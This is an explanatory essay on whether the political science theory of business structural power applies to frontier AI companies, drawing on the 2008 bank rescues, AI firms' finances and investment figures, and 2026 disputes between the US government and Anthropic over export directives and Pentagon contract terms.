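# Does the theory of business structural power apply to AI companies and transformative AI?

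## What does the theory say, and when does it hold?

The structural power of business is the influence firms have over a government because the economy, or the state itself, depends on what they do as businesses. Governments need private investment for growth, jobs and tax revenue, so a firm that supplies a lot of it can expect officials to listen to it even if it doesn't lobby. Political scientists contrast this with instrumental power, the influence firms gain by means outside their core business, such as lobbying, campaign donations and personal access to officials.

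The theory took its modern form in the 1970s to explain why elected governments of the left as well as the right tend to avoid policies that investors dislike, even when no businessman sits in the cabinet. The same question now arises about frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. But most of the evidence on the theory concerns taxes and banks.

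Structural and instrumental power differ in where the influence comes from, and effort has little to do with the distinction. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, the political scientists Culpepper and Reinke compare business to a poker player whose structural power is the cards in her hand and whose instrumental power is everything else, including her poker face and the other players' hope that she will one day offer them a job. A finance minister who used to run a bank and favours banks out of habit gives them instrumental power even if nobody lobbies. A bank that tells the same minister it can manage without government money is deliberately using structural power.

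### From lower profits to lost votes

The theory's mechanism comes from two works published in 1977. In one of them, *Politics and Markets*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom objected to treating business as one interest group among many, like unions and churches. Governments need firms to produce but have little power to make them do it, so they offer inducements such as subsidies, tariffs, tax rebates and publicly funded research. Lindblom called the result the "privileged position of business". According to a 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, he thought that business could lose some negotiations, but that a government could not displease it badly and still have a working economy.

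The sociologist Fred Block spelled out the steps in an essay that Block (1987) reprinted in *Revising state theory*. With Lindblom's part added, they run as follows:

1. A government adopts a policy, or looks likely to adopt one, that lowers the profit firms expect to make.
2. Firms invest less. Each does so for its own reasons, and they need not consult one another.
3. Unemployment rises and tax revenue falls. The state also finds it harder to borrow.
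4. Voters blame the government and may remove it.
5. Politicians who foresee all this drop the policy before any firm has cut its spending.

Block argued that investors collectively hold a "veto" over policy without coordinating, because a government of any ideology depends on the level of economic activity. These investors know their own interests but don't particularly understand what keeps capitalism going. The same dependence gives officials a reason to look for ways to encourage investment. Block did not deny that firms lobby and donate, but he thought this was "icing on the cake" and that the constraint would remain without it. The summary at the top of Jacobin's 2020 republication of the essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, adds that exceptional circumstances can loosen this constraint.

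The fifth step makes the theory hard to test. If politicians anticipate the damage, researchers will see no fall in investment and often no abandoned bill. A government that never proposes a wealth tax may fear how investors would react, or it may not want the tax.

### Taxes that leave investment alone

The chain can also break earlier, between the first and second steps. A policy can take a lot of money from the owners of firms without making new investment less attractive. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to test how much a government could redistribute this way. They concluded that the theory is false in a static sense, because with the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

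The argument depends on the choice of tax. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) describes it as a tax on uninvested profits, which amounts to a profits tax with a deduction for whatever the firm invests. Suppose a firm has 100 of profit and a project that turns 100 into 110 in a year. With no tax, the owners choose between 100 now and 110 next year, a return of 10%.

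With a 30% tax and the deduction, the owners keep 70 if the firm pays the profit out. If the firm instead invests the 100, it deducts the full amount and owes nothing this year. Next year it has 110, pays 33 in tax, and the owners keep 77. They have given up 70 to get 77, so the return is still 10%. In effect, the government has bought a 30% stake in the project, forgoing 30 of revenue now and collecting 33 later. An ordinary tax on the gain, with no deduction for the investment, would take 3 of the 10 and cut the return to 7%.

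The result changes if the government announces the tax this year but starts it next year. The owners can take out the whole 100 untaxed this year. The deduction is worth nothing, because there is no tax yet to deduct it from. If they invest the 100 instead, they get back 77, a loss of 23%.

| | Owners give up | Owners get next year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 30% tax with deduction, in force | 70 | 77 | 10% |
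| Same tax, announced but not yet in force | 100 | 77 | −23% |

Suppose the tax rate is *t* and the pre-tax return is *r*. Once the tax is established, owners give up (1 − *t*) for each unit they invest and receive (1 − *t*)(1 + *r*), so the tax cancels out. While they wait for the tax to take effect, they give up 1 and receive (1 − *t*)(1 + *r*). At a 30% tax rate, a project would then need to earn about 43% to break even. Sensible owners therefore delay investing until the tax is in force.

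Przeworski and Wallerstein think the theory may be true in a dynamic sense, because a policy that would do no harm once in place can still depress investment while people wait for it. Democracies debate taxes in public and fight elections over them, so the wait can be long. Investment can also stay depressed after the law takes effect if investors expect another increase. Wallerstein and Przeworski found that the freedom to move capital abroad tightens the limits on taxing it only when investors expect taxes to rise further. A government therefore has a lot of room to tax capital if it can persuade investors that its rate will not change.

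The model shows what a government could do with the right tax and a credible promise, but governments' actual behavior looks closer to what Block and Lindblom describe. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, followed 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with cuts in the corporate tax burden, and with larger cuts during economic crises. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that ministers try to stimulate a weak economy whatever their politics. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using country-level data.

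### The bank rescues of 2008

Culpepper and Reinke got closer by studying how individual firms refused, or failed to refuse, a single demand. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the American and British governments decided to put public money into their banks in exchange for shares. Both wanted every large bank to take part, including healthy ones. If only weak banks accepted, taking the money would reveal their weakness, and the government would own shares in only the worst banks. Healthy banks had good reason to refuse, since the government would become a shareholder and might interfere in how they were run.

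The bargaining during the crisis took only a few days, which made it possible to trace who had pressed whom. Culpepper and Reinke interviewed senior policymakers, including John Gieve, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, and checked the interviews against memoirs, official documents and the banks' accounts. They could test structural power against instrumental power by comparing American and British banks. The American banks had the stronger lobby, gave more money to politicians and spoke more often to senior Treasury officials, including its head, Hank Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs. If instrumental power decided the outcome, the American banks should have got the better deal.

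On 13 October 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the chief executives of nine major banks. Paulson's talking points included a warning that if a bank did not want the government's capital, "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". When the head of Wells Fargo complained, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said the bank would get a call the next day telling it that it was short of capital and could not raise any privately. All nine banks took the money, $125 billion in total.

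In London, HSBC refused state capital. It told the government that it neither needed nor wanted the money and would go to court if pushed, and it sent the head of its British business, rather than its chairman or chief executive, to meet the Chancellor.

The difference came from where the banks did business, not from their financial health. Between January 2007 and October 2008, HSBC lost 14% of its market value, Wells Fargo 7%, and JP Morgan, another reluctant American bank, 13%. The average British bank lost about 45%. HSBC made only about 20% of its profits in Britain, and made more in Hong Kong. Wells Fargo had 95% of its loans in the United States, and JP Morgan did about 75% of its business there. An American regulator could therefore damage most of the future income of either American bank, while a British regulator could reach only about a fifth of HSBC's.

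Culpepper and Reinke say HSBC had an outside option, a game theory term for what a firm still has if it refuses the government's terms. This differs from a threat to leave, because HSBC could stay in London, put up with an angry regulator and rely on its income from Asia. Wells Fargo was legally free to leave the United States, but it would have had to give up nearly all its business.

France and Germany help test a rival explanation, that a few big banks can act together against a government more easily than many banks can. French banking was concentrated, like Britain's, with six banks doing 80% of the lending, while German banking was more dispersed, like that of the United States. But the outcome in France resembled the American one, and the outcome in Germany resembled the British one.

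| | Concentrated banking sector? | Healthy bank that objected | Its business at home | All large banks in the plan? | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Wells Fargo | 95% of loans | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Yes | Crédit Mutuel | 94% of income | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| Britain | Yes | HSBC | About 20% of profits | No | Loss of $14 billion |
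| Germany | No | Deutsche Bank | 27% of income | No | Loss of $55 billion |

The evidence for this pattern comes from only four countries in one crisis. The taxpayer figures, which date from about 2013, also depend on how unsound the rescued banks were, so they are only a rough measure of the bargain. Barclays complicates the British case because it depended heavily on its home market but still avoided state capital by selling shares to investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Culpepper and Reinke reply that Barclays was too weak to have blocked a compulsory scheme and could opt out only because HSBC had already refused.

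The law poses a harder problem. British officials told the interviewers that they had no legal power to force capital on an unwilling bank. Culpepper and Reinke answer that American banks could also go to court, but that only a bank with little need of its regulator's goodwill can risk doing so. That is plausible for Wells Fargo, but what a government can legally order still seems to be a separate factor that a firm's foreign income cannot fully replace.

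### Why business often loses

Critics of the theory have long pointed out that business loses many political fights, which is odd if it holds a veto. Culpepper and Reinke themselves give the example of large financial firms, which routinely threatened to leave when the European Union and Switzerland moved to regulate executive pay. Lawmakers went ahead, and no exodus had followed by the time Culpepper and Reinke were writing.

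In a 2002 study of American social policy, the political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson offered a way to reconcile the losses with the theory. They argued that the prospect of lost investment "can set the agenda for governments" and rule some options out, but "cannot tell governments what to do". A minister who sees investment falling knows that something is wrong but may not know which clause of which bill to change, so firms need lobbyists to explain what they want. On this view, structural power limits the government's options, and instrumental power mostly determines which one it chooses.

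This works well for the automatic version of the theory, in which businesses make no demands, but less well when firms state their terms. HSBC's refusal settled a specific point of policy, and so could a capital strike, the deliberate withholding of investment to obtain a change in policy. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, studied policymaking in the executive branch under President Obama and concluded that scholars had overstated the importance of donations and lobbying. They argue that large banks and corporations sometimes combined disinvestment with explicit demands, and could thereby influence appointments, legislation and how officials carried out the law. At other times, a threat or a hint that business confidence might drop was enough.

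It is hard to distinguish an investment strike from an ordinary slump. In the years after 2008, firms had ordinary reasons to hold back, such as weak demand, and a company that is not investing anyway loses nothing by blaming regulation. Evidence of a strike must show that the firm would otherwise have spent the money. Still, a government that cannot tell the difference may give in to a bluff.

In *The Structural Power of Business as a Causal Hypothesis*, the political scientist Kevin Young (2016; not the co-author of the capital strike study) calls a firm that plays a large role in the economy "structurally prominent". He reserves the word "power" for cases where that prominence demonstrably changed a policy. By that test, the size of an AI company's investment budget does not by itself show that the company has power.

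### Five conditions

Firms also depend on governments. Culpepper (2016) writes in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* that the largest American banks rely on the American state for access to the market where they make most of their money, just as the state relies on them. A firm has power over a government when the government would suffer more than the firm from a break in the relationship. Together, the mechanism and the cases suggest five conditions, which a firm can meet to varying degrees.

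1. **The government needs what the firm supplies.** In Lindblom and Block this is investment. It can also be a product that the state uses to carry out its own work, which is operational dependence and can exist even where the firm invests very little.

2. **The firm can afford to withhold it.** HSBC could live with a hostile regulator and Wells Fargo could not. A firm that relies on outside finance, as many AI companies do, also has to ask how long its investors would put up with a quarrel.

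3. **The government cannot get it elsewhere.** Block's veto belongs to investors as a body. One firm holds it alone only if no rival would step in when it stopped.

4. **The government cannot order the firm to supply it, or seize the firm.** Investment is hard to command, since an official can forbid a factory more easily than conjure one up. A product that already exists is a different matter.

5. **The investment reaches the public as jobs, wages and taxes.** A ministry notices at once when its software stops working, but lost investment frightens politicians by way of voters and the budget. If capital stopped needing labour, a firm could build or cancel a great deal without most voters feeling it in their pay.

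## Do governments need AI investment more than AI companies need investors?

HSBC could refuse the British government's money in 2008 because it earned most of its profits outside Britain. An AI company in a dispute with Washington would have to rely on its own profits and whatever it could still raise from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic need new money to carry out their plans, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which pay for much of the data centre construction, already make large profits from advertising, shopping and software.

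### Who pays for the spending

OpenAI depends most heavily on investors. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It told investors that it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares.

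Raising money to cover these losses has become harder. In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion. In September the company sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand was weak, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by early November. These figures come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which also cites an estimate that OpenAI could burn through $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The company has postponed its stock market listing until the first half of 2027.

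Anthropic is in a better position. It listed on 19 November 2026 after selling shares worth $81 billion, the largest initial offering ever, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found in the company's prospectus that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, and concluded that it was already profitable. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, warned that it would probably run through its cash quickly unless it raised more.

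They disagree mainly about how far ahead to look. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $900 billion on computing, $70 billion of it in the next 12 months. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing would cover about three times that first-year amount. But the full $900 billion is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company must either keep growing very fast or raise more money from investors.

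Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Amazon, which sells computing power to Anthropic, committed to invest a further $25 billion in the company in April 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Nearly half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were payments to Microsoft, one of its investors, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that cloud companies gain from this arrangement even while AI developers lose money, because the developers spend so much on cloud computing.

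These investors have little formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, a trust can choose the majority of the board, and business partners hold mainly non-voting shares. Investors can't dismiss management, but they can refuse to buy more shares, which is a serious threat to a company with $900 billion in future bills.

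The cloud companies are different, although they too have begun to spend more than they earn. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent a combined $97 billion or so on capital expenditure in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projected that they would spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which is more than the cash their operations bring in, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that construction had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

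Alphabet depends less on investors than OpenAI does, even though its free cash flow is negative. Its existing businesses make money, but building data centres uses it up, so Alphabet would have more cash if it built less. OpenAI's operations themselves lose money.

### Could they threaten to stop?

A capital strike works only if the firm can withstand it and officials believe the threat. OpenAI would struggle to meet either condition. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its estimate for 2026, and it can't serve enough customers to reach that figure without more computers. If it announced that it would stop expanding until Congress dropped a bill, it would damage its own fundraising long before it had a noticeable effect on unemployment. Officials can work this out too, so they would have reason to doubt the threat.

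Alphabet or Microsoft could hold out much longer. Some shareholders might even welcome a pause, since many worry about overspending. But the cloud companies have signed leases of up to 30 years, and any company that paused alone would lose customers to the others.

Anthropic has enough cash to pause for a while, but it also fears its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will slow development only if the whole industry does, because it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to automate AI research. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A well-funded company can evidently postpone a training run, but cancelling its computing contracts would be a much bigger step.

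Investors could still stop the spending even if the companies wanted to continue. Block's version of the theory is about uncoordinated decisions of this kind, and the share falls of late 2026 slightly resemble what it describes. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats would slow data centre construction. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. By 4 December the Nasdaq was slightly below its 5 November level.

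So investors seem to have reacted to a policy that nobody had yet adopted. They had several other reasons to sell, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from politics. They also kept investing in the industry. Two weeks after the November drop, Anthropic sold its shares above its initial price range. OpenAI had a harder time. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

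A pullback by investors hurts AI companies first, because new capital then costs them more. It hurts the government only if the economy depends heavily enough on the companies' spending.

### What the United States would lose

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) tried to measure this dependence by comparing the actual economy with a simulated one in which the data centre boom never happened. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting.

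1. Furman started with spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction, and counted only the part above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.
2. Furman assumed that 75% of it went on imports, or about 1% of GDP. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, American investment and American imports both rise by $1 million. GDP includes investment and subtracts imports, so the purchase adds nothing to it directly.
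3. The simulation then allowed for effects on the rest of the economy. Extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, for example, which holds back house building.

Furman estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. He then added the effect of rising AI-related share prices, which make shareholders richer and more willing to spend. Together, he estimated, the two effects raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

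If both the construction boom and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Half a percent of GDP is about $170 billion, which would matter to any administration, but Furman calls the effect "nothing resembling a recession". Neil Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, similarly estimated that a pullback would reduce American growth by about 0.3 points, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Stephen Brown added that data centres take so long to build that work would continue for some time after new plans stopped.

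Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more than the United States, since they make and export much of the equipment. The damage to the United States is limited because it imports that equipment.

These estimates may be too low. In FRB/US, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, but a real bust could be worse if lenders lost money and cut credit to other businesses. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how private credit, leases and structured finance increasingly pay for data centres, which makes it harder to tell who would bear the losses. Furman also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and presents the simulation as one model's result, not as definitive.

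### Why other estimates are much larger

Some analysts credit AI with between a third and two thirds of recent American growth. Much of their apparent conflict with Furman comes from measuring different things. A common method divides the increase in AI-related investment by the increase in GDP, without subtracting the imports that the investment requires.

Furman's own figures can produce a large or a small number. If the economy grew by 2% a year, it grew by about 4.5% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026.

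| What counts as AI's contribution | Size, as % of GDP | Share of 4.5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All extra data centre spending | 1.3 | 29% |
| The same spending minus imports | 0.3 | 7% |
| Furman's simulation, with share gains | 0.6 | 13% |

The share rises further if an analyst includes all spending on software and computers, or picks a few months in which the rest of the economy barely grew. These calculations can be correct as accounting but still be a poor guide to what would happen if AI investment stopped, because they leave out what people would otherwise have done with the money. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and some of that decline might reverse if AI companies stopped competing for builders, electricity and loans.

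Furman's measure is the better one for a government deciding whether to regulate, but politicians may act on the larger one. The political scientist Cornelia Woll (2016) argues in *Politics in the Interest of Capital* that structural power depends partly on what officials believe about the economy. A president who thinks AI supplies half of all growth will be much more cautious about regulating it than one who accepts Furman's estimate. Woll's argument helps explain how an industry could have more power than its contribution to GDP would justify.

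Share prices might add to that power. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Losses on shares fall mostly on richer households, whose views seem to matter more to politicians. Woll cites political scientist Martin Gilens's study of 1,779 policy questions, in which the preferences of affluent Americans had almost twice as much effect on policy as those of business groups. A stock market crash could therefore worry politicians even if few people lost their jobs.

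The 2026 elections are evidence against the theory. Ortutay reports that Texas and Georgia, which both offer incentives for data centres, elected governors who had vowed to stop new construction. Lindblom would have expected candidates to promise more investment, but these candidates won while promising less. The theory could still hold if the governors back down once they are in office and see the effect on their budgets, so their decisions in 2027 will be a useful test.

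### A few firms with many rivals

The American government might need AI investment without needing any particular company to provide it. Five companies do much of the spending, and a similarly small group develops the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI as the main American developers. It found that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI choose open-source models, though these are becoming more popular among some heavy users.

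Whether this counts as concentrated depends on the comparison. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

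| Part of the AI industry | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

By this measure, the hardest companies to replace are suppliers to the chip industry, many of them outside the United States. The figure for models probably overstates how much choice governments have. A ministry that wants help with routine paperwork has a dozen suppliers, but an intelligence agency that wants the most capable model may have only two or three. The suppliers are also less independent than their number suggests, since cloud companies own stakes in the developers they compete with.

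There may be fewer companies to choose from over time. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that the market for these models tends to concentrate in a few companies, because large developers get more out of their computing power, data and skilled staff. One reason is the cost of training. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, while a company with 100 million needs only $100. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model.

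Concentration makes a deliberate investment strike possible, because a large firm can see that its decision matters and can attach a demand to it. The investors in Block's theory were each too small to do this. Concentration also leaves the government with fewer replacements for a firm that withholds investment.

But a few large firms can still compete fiercely, and a government can switch from one to another, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon, the largest spender, planned capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, a little over a quarter of the five companies' total. On Furman's figures, if the damage is proportional to spending, Amazon's complete withdrawal would reduce growth in the first year by only about an eighth of a percentage point. The loss would probably be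 even smaller, because chips are scarce and rivals would want to buy the ones Amazon gave up.

The United States can do without almost any single AI company, but it has no ready substitute for the whole industry. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

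### When nobody organises

Woll's study of the 2008 bank rescues gives a reason to doubt the implication that AI companies would be most powerful if they acted together. She compared two pairs of similar countries, France with Germany and Denmark with Ireland, and found that taxpayers did worse where the banks failed to organise.

French bankers spoke to one another every day and designed a joint lending scheme with the government. Danish banks paid into a private fund that helped deal with failing banks. In Germany, cooperation broke down after the head of Deutsche Bank said he would be ashamed to take public money. Irish banks met the government one or two at a time. By 2011, the French and Danish governments had made small profits on their bank rescues, while Germany had lost 0.7% of GDP and Ireland 22.3%.

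Woll compares the bargaining to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Every government had to prevent a collapse. A government could ask banks to share the cost if they had organised, but otherwise it had nobody to make a deal with and paid most of the bill itself. Culpepper and Reinke instead attribute the difference between France and Germany to how much the healthy banks earned abroad. With so few countries to compare, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

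If Woll is right, AI companies might get more from a government in an unplanned crash than from an organised strike, because a company that can't credibly threaten to stop building can still run out of money. Van Nieuwerburgh already projects that developers will never complete 226.9 gigawatts of planned American data centre capacity, more than the 182.8 gigawatts they will bring into operation by 2032. If lenders to unfinished projects faced large losses at the same time, officials would have to decide whether to rescue them, and there might be no industry body able to share the cost.

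The banks had much more power over governments, however, because their collapse would have cut off credit to everyone else. Ireland initially committed support worth 328% of its GDP to its banks. A government that expects to lose half a percentage point of growth can let AI companies fail, provided that the losses stay with their shareholders and don't bring down the lenders.

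## Can governments compel or take over AI companies?

A government doesn't need to bargain with a company it can command. In Block's theory, investors have power partly because officials can't order people to invest. But an AI model already exists, so officials could in principle order its owner to switch it off or hand it over, or they could take over the company. In 2026 the American government stopped one company with a single letter, failed to make the same company supply its model on the Pentagon's terms, and held talks about owning part of the industry but went no further.

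### Stopping a model

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Access returned on 1 July.

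The two sides disagreed about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier. Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which rival models could also find. The government did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

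The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. It allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Officials had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible, but how far it stretches depends on what counts as the export:

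- **The model's weights**, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit the law best. But customers use the model over the internet and never receive the weights. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some of those needed to fix the safeguards.
- **The model's answers** might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify a complete ban only if the company's filters didn't work, which was the point in dispute.
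- **Remote use of the model** is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

Whatever the merits of these arguments, Anthropic complied the same evening. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the administration has not released the framework behind it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, also examines unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Other companies have good reason to agree to the government's requests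 after seeing Anthropic lose its best product in one evening.

The June order also weakens the kind of outside option that HSBC had in Hong Kong. An American AI company may have as many foreign customers as HSBC, but the US government can order it to switch off the model they use.

The main limit on this power is that using it can harm the government's own interests. Rozenshtein thought that officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That risk gives the industry as a whole a kind of structural power, but it did not prevent Anthropic from losing its two best models for 19 days.

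### Making a company supply its model

A government that wants to use a model gains nothing by switching it off. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about use, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how it developed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

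On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop both restrictions. He said that otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract within hours.

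Losing the Pentagon as a customer would hardly have hurt Anthropic. A two-year, $200 million agreement is worth $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was far more dangerous, because it applied even to work unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, and Anthropic can't run its models without cloud companies like these.

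Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts have so far disagreed.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
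| Main ruling | 27 August: designation and contractor ban unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In March, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in the California case and criticised the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In August she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court was more deferential to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national security work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government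 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Neither ruling forces Anthropic to supply Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic still hasn't agreed to do so, and the Pentagon got what it wanted from another supplier.

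### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closest to a general power to command production. It lets the president make a firm accept a government contract and fill it before other orders. Presidents have used the act to get weapons and, during the Covid pandemic, medical supplies. President Biden also relied on it in 2023 to make AI companies report their largest training runs.

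The Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act let a firm turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A court would therefore have had to decide whether Claude without the two restrictions was the same product Anthropic already supplied.

The Pentagon would have had a reasonable case. The restrictions existed only in the contract, so removing them meant changing some wording. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions had always been among its terms. If Claude itself declined some military tasks, the Pentagon would also have needed Anthropic to retrain it, which looks more like ordering a new product.

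Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has settled the point. Lin noted that the threat was hard to reconcile with the designation, since the government would have been treating Anthropic as essential to national security under the Act while designating it a danger. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is persuasive if the military has no other supplier, but weaker if the company has offered to help the military replace it.

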